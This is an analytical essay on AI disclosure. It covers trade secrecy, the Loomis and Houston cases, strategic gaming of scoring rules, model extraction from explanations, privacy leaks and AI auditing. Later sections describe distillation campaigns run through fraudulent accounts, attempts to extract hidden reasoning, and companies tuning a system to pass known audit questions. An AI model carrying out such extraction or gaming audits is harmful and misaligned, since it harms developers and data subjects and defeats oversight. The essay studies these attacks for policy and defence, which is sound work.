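An organisation that cares only about its trust ratings has to weigh the trust it would lose by disclosing its use of AI against the larger loss if somebody else revealed it. If, for example, disclosure lowers trust by 4 points and exposure lowers it by 10, staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Some organisations seem to be taking that risk. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a memo in which the editor-in-chief of Business Insider allowed journalists to draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers.

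A legal duty to disclose the use of AI changes organisations' incentives only if someone enforces it. Schilke and Reimann warn that under weak enforcement, organisations that comply lose trust while rivals that stay silent do not. They recommend strong enforcement and publicity that presents the use of AI as normal. Such publicity might protect honest firms, but only by making people less alert to AI in general, including where they have reason to worry.

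Organisations may also gain less from not disclosing their use of AI as people start to suspect it everywhere. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues found that when research abstracts had no disclosure, readers speculated about who or what had written them. Disclosure ended the speculation and made readers trust the abstracts more. A lender that says nothing about its model is in a similar position, since about half of its applicants probably assume it has one.

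## When can a trade secret justify withholding an explanation?

A lender that won't explain why it refused a loan may say that its model is a trade secret. Parts of the model probably are, but the reasons for a single refusal are much harder to protect, because they are mostly facts about the applicant.

According to Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), American law treats information as a trade secret if it isn't generally known, is valuable to its holder because the public doesn't know it, and is subject to reasonable precautions to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets the same conditions and specifies that the information must not be generally known among people who normally deal with such information. If every rival bank knows that late payments predict default, that fact isn't a trade secret, even if loan applicants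 don't know it.

A lender therefore has to claim trade secrecy separately for each kind of information, rather than for its whole system, and some of these claims are far stronger than others.

| Information | Claim to secrecy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| That the lender uses a model | Very weak | Rivals already assume it |
| Categories of input | Usually weak | The application form reveals most of them, though an unusual data source might qualify |
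| The applicant's own data | Very weak | The applicant knows much of it and often has a legal right to see the rest |
| Error rates | Weak | They show how well the model works, not how to build it |
| Weights (here, the contents of the trees) | Strong | A rival could copy them and get the same predictions |
| Code | Mixed | Much of it may be standard software that anyone can download |
| Training data | Strong for the records, weak for a general description | The records come from years of lending |

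A letter that gives the main reasons and one change that would have led to approval uses the first three rows and reveals very little about the trees.

Katyal explains that nobody can tell whether source code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosing it could destroy the secret, so most companies simply assert that it qualifies. In a New Jersey dispute over a breathalyser, the code turned out to consist mainly of general algorithms that arguably didn't qualify.

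Even a genuine secret isn't automatically exempt from disclosure. Trade secret law lets an owner sue people who take or use the information improperly, and Cofone and Strandburg point out that disclosure ordered by a government never counts as improper. The EU directive also leaves in place laws that require disclosure in the public interest. In CK's case, the Court of Justice told courts and regulators to weigh the interests on both sides.

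### Two secret scores in American courts

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe, which rated Loomis high risk. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Northpointe wouldn't disclose how COMPAS weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure.

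The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check his criminal record and his answers to the questionnaire, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Courts could still consult the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores also had to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that the company kept its method secret.

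Loomis could check the inputs, but not whether COMPAS had weighed them sensibly. An applicant who confirms that their card balances are correct has the same problem with the 14%. The warnings don't solve it, since a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

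Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district used a statistical system from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its equations and code secret. The district also told teachers it couldn't promptly correct a single mistake, because it would have to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

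In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He didn't think SAS, the algorithm's vendor, had to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

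The Houston approach seems better, because it lets the company keep its secret without making the teachers bear the consequences. It doesn't directly help the loan applicant, though, because constitutional due process binds public bodies. Someone refused by a private lender has to rely on statutes such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### When the supplier holds the secret

Northpointe and SAS supplied the models, while the court and the school district made the decisions. Neither the court nor the district could have given a full explanation. A lender that buys its model is in the same position if the supplier sends only a score and the contract forbids the lender to examine the model.

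Some suppliers have withheld even the results of analysing their customers' own data. Katyal describes a dispute between the New York police and Palantir, whose software mapped connections among arrest records, number plates and parking tickets. When the police decided to switch to IBM, Palantir refused to hand over a readable version of the data.

The duty to explain usually falls on the organisation that makes the decision, even if another company built the model. An American lender can't satisfy Regulation B by saying that its supplier won't explain the model. In *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024), Nannini reports that Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles read the GDPR in a similar way, suggesting that a company can't lawfully use a system it can't explain. Cofone and Strandburg would let policymakers ban an algorithm if the organisation using it can't say how often it errs. Rules like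 these make secrecy a commercial problem for suppliers, because customers can't use a model if the supplier withholds the information the rules require.

But the supplier may not have the whole explanation either, because it knows how the model works but the lender knows who applies and why the cut-off was set at 10%. A model that errs on 8% of the supplier's test cases might err on 15% of the lender's applicants, and the two companies would have to share information to discover this.

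### What secrecy protects

Developers have a commercial reason to keep some information secret. Suppose a lender spends £2 million discovering that a pattern of repayments predicts default. A rival that can read this in a published model gets the discovery for nothing. Lenders that expect this will spend less on research, and with worse models they will turn away more people who would have repaid.

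Patents and copyright offer weak protection for software. According to Katyal, two US Supreme Court decisions, in 2010 and 2014, essentially ended patent protection for software like COMPAS. Copyright covers only the exact expression of a program, so a competitor can write its own code for the same method. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits partly because they have little other protection.

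Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for good models in competitive markets but think it justifies less secrecy than companies want. Competitors can usually buy a product and take it apart, or arrive at the same idea independently, so secrecy tends not to last. Nobody can buy a lender's model and take it apart, because its decisions go to thousands of separate applicants. Lending also produces training records at little cost, and competitors can't obtain them. The lender might therefore keep its advantage long after it has recovered its investment.

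The case for secrecy is weaker still when a public agency commissions a model, since the agency's payment can cover the cost of development. If a model is bad, secrecy protects little worth copying, but outsiders can't tell whether it is good unless they know something about its errors.

### Is the lender protecting an investment or hiding a fault?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has interests of its own, and the principal can't easily see what the agent does. Cofone and Strandburg argue that organisations making important decisions, including some private ones, are to varying degrees agents of the public. A lender's lawyers would give the same reason for keeping its model secret whether the lender wanted to protect an expensive discovery or hide that it had spent almost nothing on predicting repayment among a small minority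 group.

Cofone and Strandburg therefore want to begin by disclosing how a model's decisions are distributed across groups and its *error profile*, which shows what kinds of mistakes it makes and for whom. Both reveal little about the model's design. Suppose the lender's model misjudges 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each of two groups.

| Mistakes per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
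| Refused, but would have repaid | 50 | 100 |
| Approved, but defaulted | 100 | 50 |

The overall error rate is 15% for both groups, but the lender wrongly denies group B twice as many loans. Under the proposal, this difference would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could rebut by justifying the pattern. COMPAS had a similar imbalance. Its overall error rates for black and white defendants were close, but it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

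Unequal error rates don't prove bad faith. If two groups default at different rates, a model will generally have different error rates for each, even if 14% of the people it scores at a 14% risk default in both groups. This is a good reason to use the figures to raise questions, as Cofone and Strandburg do, rather than to draw conclusions.

In practice, the lender can't directly observe the first row of the table, because those people never got a loan. Cofone and Strandburg reply that it can estimate its errors and publish its method, and that failing to produce an error profile is itself a warning sign. That seems harsh on a lender that could find out directly only by approving some people it expects to default. Their fallback, that the lender can always count how many people it approved in each group, is more reasonable.

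They also say that error profiles raise no legitimate concern about trade secrets, which is slightly too strong. A rival that learned the lender was wrongly refusing hundreds of self-employed plumbers could try to win those customers. But the plumbers would then get loans, so it's hard to see this as a reason for secrecy.

### Employees who can see inside

Katyal argues that whistleblowers could partly make up for secrecy, since people often don't know that an algorithm has discriminated against them and so never bring a case. Someone who works on the algorithm may know about a fault long before any applicant suspects it.

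The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already protects whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. A data scientist could therefore give a regulator the lender's trees and test results showing that the model marks down applicants because of their religion.

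The immunity doesn't cover sending the same files to a newspaper, or reporting a practice that is strange but legal, such as penalising people who apply at three in the morning. It also doesn't stop the lender from firing the employee, which is a matter for other laws. The EU directive is broader in one respect, because it protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest even if they tell someone other than an official or a lawyer.

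Legislators often consider paying whistleblowers. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, whom Katyal cites, concluded from a survey experiment that offering money may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when misconduct offends people's ethics strongly enough. They asked about 2,000 employees how they would respond to a company defrauding the government. Discrimination might offend employees that strongly, but they first have to recognise it, which is difficult if the lender has never compared its error rates across groups.

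### Training-data summaries

California and the EU have tried to write disclosure rules that let companies keep trade secrets. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. The European Commission's template asks companies, except smaller ones, to name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content taken.

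xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block the California law in December 2025. It described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that forcing it to publish trade secrets amounted to taking its property without compensation, that the law compelled it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague.

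In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI hadn't described its secrets specifically enough. The company had argued that differences between developers' datasets matter commercially, but it hadn't alleged that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so a more specific claim might succeed. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that wasn't enough to suspend the law.

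xAI's appeal reached oral argument on 18 November 2026, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The ruling could matter well beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear it could nullify other disclosure laws.

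The property argument depends partly on timing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that courts ask whether a company could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, more than two years before the governor signed it, which helps xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts those summaries, xAI will find it hard to show that it would lose anything valuable by complying.

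The summaries are safe to publish largely because they contain so little. OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says data collection began around 2018. Popular AI notes that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator may find a source to investigate but not learn whether a developer used a particular drawing. AI researchers supporting the law told the appeals court that undisclosed data can also conceal benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). This happens when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it, which inflates its scores.

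Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that longer lists would solve the problem, because they wouldn't explain why developers chose the data. For example, large developers' web crawlers select pages by rules that outsiders don't know, and earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr is right that a list leaves out the reasons, but the illustrator's question is simpler, and a list of works could answer it without explaining how the crawler chose them.

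The amount of detail a company can safely disclose depends on its product. Cofone and Strandburg count data sources among the facts that competitors can't exploit, while xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account. Both may be right, because a lender reveals no secret by saying that it uses credit records, whereas finding good sources can be a large part of a language model developer's work.

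### Blacking out the secrets

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish reports on them, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

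Sokhansanj calls such provisions a safety valve, because they make it harder for a company to claim that the state has taken its property, though they may also undercut transparency. A labelled redaction, like the "EXEMPT" entries in Britain's algorithm records, at least shows readers that something is missing, which a vague summary doesn't.

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to redact, and no official has to approve the redactions first. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. A reader of the public version can't verify the claims in a redacted passage and has to rely on officials or on outside reviewers who have seen the full report.

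### Contracts, protective orders and partial disclosure

A lender can deal with a supplier's secrecy most easily before signing the contract. The lender could require the supplier to give reasons for each decision, report error rates for the lender's own applicants, let the lender rerun old applications, and let it show the documentation to courts and regulators. A large bank might get these terms. A small credit union whose potential suppliers all refuse them would need a law that imposes the same duties on every supplier.

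Suppliers may still withdraw rather than comply. Katyal recounts how North Carolina required makers of electronic voting machines to place their source code in escrow with an agency approved by the state's elections board. The manufacturer Diebold fought the requirement in court in 2005 and eventually left the state, even though the law didn't require it to publish the code. A government that sets such conditions has to be willing to lose a supplier, which is easier when there are others.

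Once a dispute reaches court, a judge can issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and experts see the secret, or can examine it privately. These options undermine the claim that a company must choose between winning a case and giving its model to competitors. They are much less useful to someone refused a €10 phone contract, who would have to pay an expert far more than the contract is worth. Non-disclosure agreements can give researchers similar access without a lawsuit, but if the company writes the terms, it could stop them from publishing an embarrassing result.

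Cofone and Strandburg list several kinds of partial disclosure, including general descriptions, statistics about the training data, and code with the sensitive parts removed. They acknowledge that describing a model as "fair" won't reveal that its training data favoured one group. Similarly, if a lender removes the weights from its code, an auditor may see that the model uses postcodes but not how much they affect its decisions.

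One proposal is to release information in phases. A lender would first disclose its data sources, the model's purpose and the error profile. If the lender was found to be wrongly refusing one group twice as often as another and couldn't justify this, a regulator could demand the test results and eventually the model's decision trees. Lenders with good results would keep most of their secrets, and fuller disclosure would mainly affect models that are less worth protecting because their results are bad.

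The first phase is the weak point, because the lender calculates its own error rates. It could count a loan as bad after one missed payment or after six, and it could combine two groups whose results look better together. Cofone and Strandburg would make organisations publish their methods alongside the figures, so that outsiders could at least object to a definition that favours the lender.

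## Does disclosure help people game, copy or attack a system?

A lender may object to disclosure even where it has no trade secret to protect, because applicants could game the model, rivals could copy it, or someone could use it to find out about past borrowers. Each of these requires different information. An applicant trying to game the model has to know which inputs count and roughly where the cut-off is, and a refusal letter might help with that. A rival trying to copy the model has to see its answers to a great many applications, so it would need thousands of letters. Someone looking into a past borrower needs detailed output about that person, so they would need the letter sent to that borrower.

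### Paying to reach the pass mark

Suppose a lender scores applicants and approves anyone with at least 10 points. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Each extra point takes money and effort worth 2 to them, and a loan is worth 5, so they will add at most 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 points. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know how to raise their scores, and the loans go to people who start at 10 or above. Once the lender publishes the rule, everyone who starts at 7.5 or above can get a loan.

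The lender could respond by raising the pass mark to 12.5.

| Starting score | Secret rule, pass mark 10 | Public rule, pass mark 10 | Public rule, pass mark 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 8 | Refused | Pays 4, approved | Refused |
| 10 | Approved | Approved | Pays 5, approved |
| 11 | Approved | Approved | Pays 3, approved |
| 12.5 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

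The loans now go to the same people as under the secret rule, so the lender is no worse off. But an applicant who starts at 10 has to spend 5 to show it, which uses up the loan's whole value. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Dragan and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that when an institution gains by toughening its rule against strategic applicants, the burden on applicants rises too.

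They also show that the harm can be greatest for disadvantaged groups. Suppose a point costs 4 instead of 2 for people with less time or money. These people can then gain only 1.25 points, so the lender refuses one who starts at 10 and reaches at most 11.25, but approves an equally reliable applicant who is better off.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what openness costs the designer of an algorithm:

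$$\text{price of transparency}=\frac{\text{designer's cost when users know the algorithm}}{\text{designer's cost when they don't}}$$

The top line assumes that the designer has already chosen the best rule for users who will respond to it. In the example, if 10 was the right pass mark to begin with, the price is exactly 1, because raising the mark restores the original decisions. The ratio leaves out the 5 that the applicant spends.

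The example also assumes that every applicant learns the rule and acts on it. This seems unlikely, since most readers of layered privacy notices apparently never opened the full policy. If only a few applicants buy points, a lender that raises the mark to 12.5 will refuse reliable people who start at 11 and didn't know they needed to do anything.

### Changes that make repayment likelier

For many inputs, an applicant who improves their score also becomes a better borrower. Paying off £2,300 of card debt, for example, lowers an applicant's monthly payments and makes them more likely to keep up with a new loan. The lender has good reason to welcome that change, and Cofone and Strandburg wouldn't call it gaming. But an applicant who waits until breakfast to avoid a penalty for applying at three in the morning is as risky as before.

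Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, use game theory to show that a firm can gain by publishing its algorithm even when people respond strategically. In their model, a firm that is hiring uses two kinds of features to separate strong candidates from weak ones. *Causal* features, such as relevant training, make someone better at the job. *Correlational* features tend to go with being a strong candidate but do not themselves benefit the firm. A summary from the researchers' university, Carnegie Mellon, titled *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), gives wearing glasses as an example of a correlational feature.

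While the algorithm is secret, strong candidates get credit for wearing glasses, so they can train less. Once the firm publishes it, everybody wears glasses, and the firm can no longer use them to distinguish between candidates. Strong candidates then have to train more to stand out, which is what the firm wanted. In some cases the algorithm also predicts better than it did when it was secret.

The same thing could happen to the lender's rule about the time of day. If reliable people mostly apply in the daytime, a secret rule lets some of them through with modest savings. Once the lender publishes the rule, everyone applies in the daytime, so reliable applicants have to build up savings to set themselves apart. Savings set them apart only if unreliable applicants find saving harder, since otherwise both groups would save.

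The openness that campaigners demand on applicants' behalf can therefore hurt applicants and benefit the firm that resisted it. Wang, Huang and colleagues find that the firm benefits under a broad set of conditions, but they analysed a mathematical model and had no data on how often real markets meet those conditions. They also left out privacy and competition, which may give a firm other reasons for secrecy.

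Some inputs are hard to classify in this way. A job candidate who knows that an algorithm rewards confidence might prepare better or might only act confident during the interview. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of algorithmic evaluation, raises the hope that openness will reduce interviewees' stress and the worry that it will encourage this sort of impression management.

A lender can check whether gaming is a problem using its own records. It could look at people it refused because of their card balances who later reapplied and got a loan with an estimated default risk of 8%. If about 8% of them default, their risk has fallen as much as the lender estimated. If 15% default, while first-time applicants with the same estimate default at 8%, some of the reapplicants probably improved their figures without reducing their risk.

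### What a copier learns from an explanation

An explanation can reveal much more about a model than an answer of "approve" or "decline", which reveals very little. One type of feature attribution reports the model's *gradient*, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each input changes. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, those slopes are the weights, so a single explanation reveals nearly the whole model.

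Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that a simple kind of neural network can also be copied quickly from its gradients. The number of gradients needed doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has. According to *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of how explanations can leak information, copying a network with $h$ internal units and $d$ inputs takes on the order of $h\log h$ gradients, compared with at least $dh$ answers without explanations. With 100 units and 1,000 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, that is a few hundred gradients compared with 100,000 answers. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, while a copy that learned from answers alone needed 1,000.

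These results don't transfer directly to the lender's trees. A tree's output moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and reveals almost nothing. Counterfactuals are closer to the refusal letter, because each one shows where a decision flips. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study on a standard set of personal records in which a copied model matched the original's answers about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals.

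A figure like 93% doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because a copier with only the system's answers would also have had some success. Oksuz and colleagues want researchers to compare the same attacker with and without explanations, and point out that many studies change other things as well. One study that kept most other things fixed found that explanations raised a copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on a harder set of photographs. These gains are much smaller than the comparison of 10 queries with 1,000 suggests.

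Switching explanations off doesn't end the risk, because someone trying to copy a system can still learn from its answers. The number of answers they can get matters more than whether explanations are included. A lender that checks identity before each application would probably notice one person submitting a thousand applications. If it also ran a website where anybody could enter made-up details and instantly get reasons for a decision, it would need to limit the number of tries.

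### Rival developers and hidden reasoning

Companies that sell access to language models have published evidence of copying through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival can distil them without permission.

The public dispute began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. According to Just Security, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other leading developers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

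In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, though it says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers.

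Developers respond partly by withholding a model's full chain of thought from customers, a practice that the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes as typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) says this "protected reasoning" can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce a model's abilities.

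*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许 on Anthropic's October announcement, describes the company's test of how much hiding a model's full reasoning hinders copying. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full text lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points. The model trained on summaries was still capable, although nobody can tell how much of its score it owed to Claude without knowing its score before training.

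O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security work, where exact reasoning made better training material than high-level summaries. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that hiding the raw text probably won't work if enough information leaks out to approximate it.

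Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new measures have cut the data taken by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The quality of rivals' models may not fall by as much. Anthropic also defends secrecy on safety grounds, because developers have released distilled models without comparable safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. A company with purely commercial motives would make the same argument, but 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

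O'Shei objects to withholding the reasoning text because customers pay for it and need it to trace what an automated process did. It often gives the first sign that something is going wrong. Although the text doesn't always reflect how the system reached its decision, a lender investigating a strange refusal would rather have it than a summary.

A lender needs only one record for a disputed refusal, while the distillation campaigns ran to millions of exchanges. A supplier could therefore release the full reasoning for a single contested decision and give a rival almost nothing to train on. But the requests are hard to tell apart because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, people also use the same kinds of request for harmless purposes.

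### Leaks about past borrowers

An explanation of one person's result can reveal something about another person. According to *DeepLeak* (2026), *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first paper to demonstrate that explanations can show whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A lender trains its model on past borrowers, so an employer or a former spouse might learn from its explanations that somebody once borrowed from it. That could be embarrassing if the lender specialises in people with debt problems.

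The leak arises because models tend to fit the people in their training data more closely than they fit other people. Explanations for the two groups can therefore differ slightly, for example in the size of the smallest change that would get a person approved.

A high success rate in an experiment may mean little in practice. Suppose a test flags 90% of past borrowers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In a town of 10,000 adults that includes 100 past borrowers, it flags 90 borrowers and 990 other people, so a flagged person is a borrower only about 8% of the time. A test that flagged only 20 people, all correctly, would be a greater threat to those 20. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well these attacks work when false alarms are rare.

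*DeepLeak* describes newer studies in which researchers inferred people's race and gender from explanations of their records, and others in which they reconstructed private inputs from SHAP values on leading commercial platforms. These attacks threaten the person whose result is explained, if somebody steals the explanation or sees it online. A letter with 20 exact SHAP values might expose a loan applicant's income without mentioning it, while a letter with four reasons in words gives away much less. A lender that sends the SHAP values should guard the letter as carefully as the application form.

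The best-known protection is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that no single person's record has much effect on what comes out. If $D$ and $D'$ are sets of training data that differ by one person's record, a method $M$ has to satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of possible outputs $S$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including a particular borrower can make any given output at most about 10.5% likelier, so the output is weak evidence that the borrower was there.

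Noise makes the explanations less faithful if the lender adds it to them, and may make the model less accurate if the lender adds it during training. No defence covers every leak. For example, a limit on queries doesn't protect an applicant whose letter somebody has already stolen.

### What a lender can safely publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues observe that most firms keep their algorithms secret and cite gaming as the reason. Nobody seems to have counted how many of those firms have evidence that gaming happens or would do much harm. The AI developers have offered evidence, including counts of accounts and tests of copied models, but it supports little beyond hiding raw reasoning.

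Helen Toner, who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, makes a similar distinction in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She argues that rivals can't steal a whole model through distillation, and that its importance to Chinese developers is unclear from public information. She says that worries about intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information about risks. She wants developers to share the results of risk tests, the goals they train models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI has taken over their own research. Very little of this overlaps with the weights, training methods and data that a rival would want. She would send the most sensitive test results, such as those on biological weapons, to the government instead of the public.

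A claim that disclosure would be dangerous is especially weak when the information has already been disclosed. An American lender that has sent 10,000 refusal letters citing high credit card balances can't hide that factor from people who want to game its system by leaving it off its website.

For the lender's five layers, the risks look roughly like this:

| Layer | Gaming | Copying | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
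| Notice | None | None | None |
| Plain summary | Slight | None | None |
| Explanation of the decision | Some, if it names an input that is easy to fake | Slight, unless someone can collect thousands | Serious if a stranger gets the letter |
| Technical documentation | Some, if it gives exact rules | Slight for error rates | Slight for large groups |
| Access to the model and data | High | High | High |

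The lender can therefore publish the notice and the summary and send the explanation only to the applicant. It can also publish most of the technical documentation after some editing. An error rate for self-employed plumbers over 60 in one small town might describe three people, so the lender should merge groups that small before publishing.

Deciding whether to disclose exact rules takes more thought. The lender can safely explain how debt and savings affect the estimate, because applicants who respond by reducing debt or saving more usually become better borrowers. But if the lender checks for the same phone number on six applications, publishing that check would mainly teach fraudsters to buy more phones, while honest applicants would have nothing to change. The penalty for applying at three in the morning would also stop working once people knew about it, but disclosing it would let honest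 shift workers avoid it by applying later.

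## Can confidential access for auditors stand in for public disclosure?

A lender that won't publish its model can let an auditor examine it in confidence and publish a conclusion, for example that the lender's refusal letters are accurate. The lender keeps its trade secrets, and applicants get an assurance from someone other than the lender, but the public has to accept the conclusion without seeing most of the evidence for it. The value of the conclusion depends on how much the auditor could see and who decided what they could publish.

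### What each kind of access can establish

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) found that external audits of the most advanced AI systems had mostly relied on *black-box* access, where the auditor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. They contrasted this with *white-box* access, which lets an auditor inspect and modify the model, and *outside-the-box* access to documents, training data, code and the company's own test results.

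| Access to the lender's system | What the auditor could do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit pairs of applications that differ in one respect; rerun the applications behind a sample of letters | A rule they never thought to test |
| Queries and documents | Learn why the cut-off is 10% and what the lender's own tests found | Faults that the lender never looked for or never wrote down |
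| The model and its data | Search every tree; recalculate error rates for each group | Whether this is the model that decides real applications |

One rule raises the risk of people who apply between midnight and four in the morning. An auditor who can only submit queries will find it if they happen to vary the time of application. An auditor with access to the trees can search them for every question about time in a few seconds. The documents might show that a data scientist noticed the rule and a manager kept it, which neither the queries nor the trees would reveal.

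Casper and colleagues point out that queries can prove that a fault exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that it doesn't. A company that knows the auditor's questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, they could check whether the model's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be much better evidence that the model doesn't pander, although the methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

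*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries because they work on any kind of model, carry less risk of leaks, and show what the system does in practice. Documents, unlike outputs, can be out of date or self-serving. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than it seems to. Google went further in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

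The auditing profession distinguishes *limited* assurance from the stronger *reasonable* assurance. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), auditors who have less than a minimum of access can offer only limited assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also ties higher assurance to deeper access, and includes meeting notes and decision logs among the things an auditor should see.

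Giving auditors deeper access creates another place from which secrets can leak. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the company's own servers without copying the model, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts what companies tell it into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive work (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). It has still had near misses, including one in May 2026, when attackers tried to reach its internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive.

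### Checking explanations without the model

Suppose a consumer organisation collects thousands of the lender's letters but has no access to its model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many letters it would need to tell whether the explanations in them were true.

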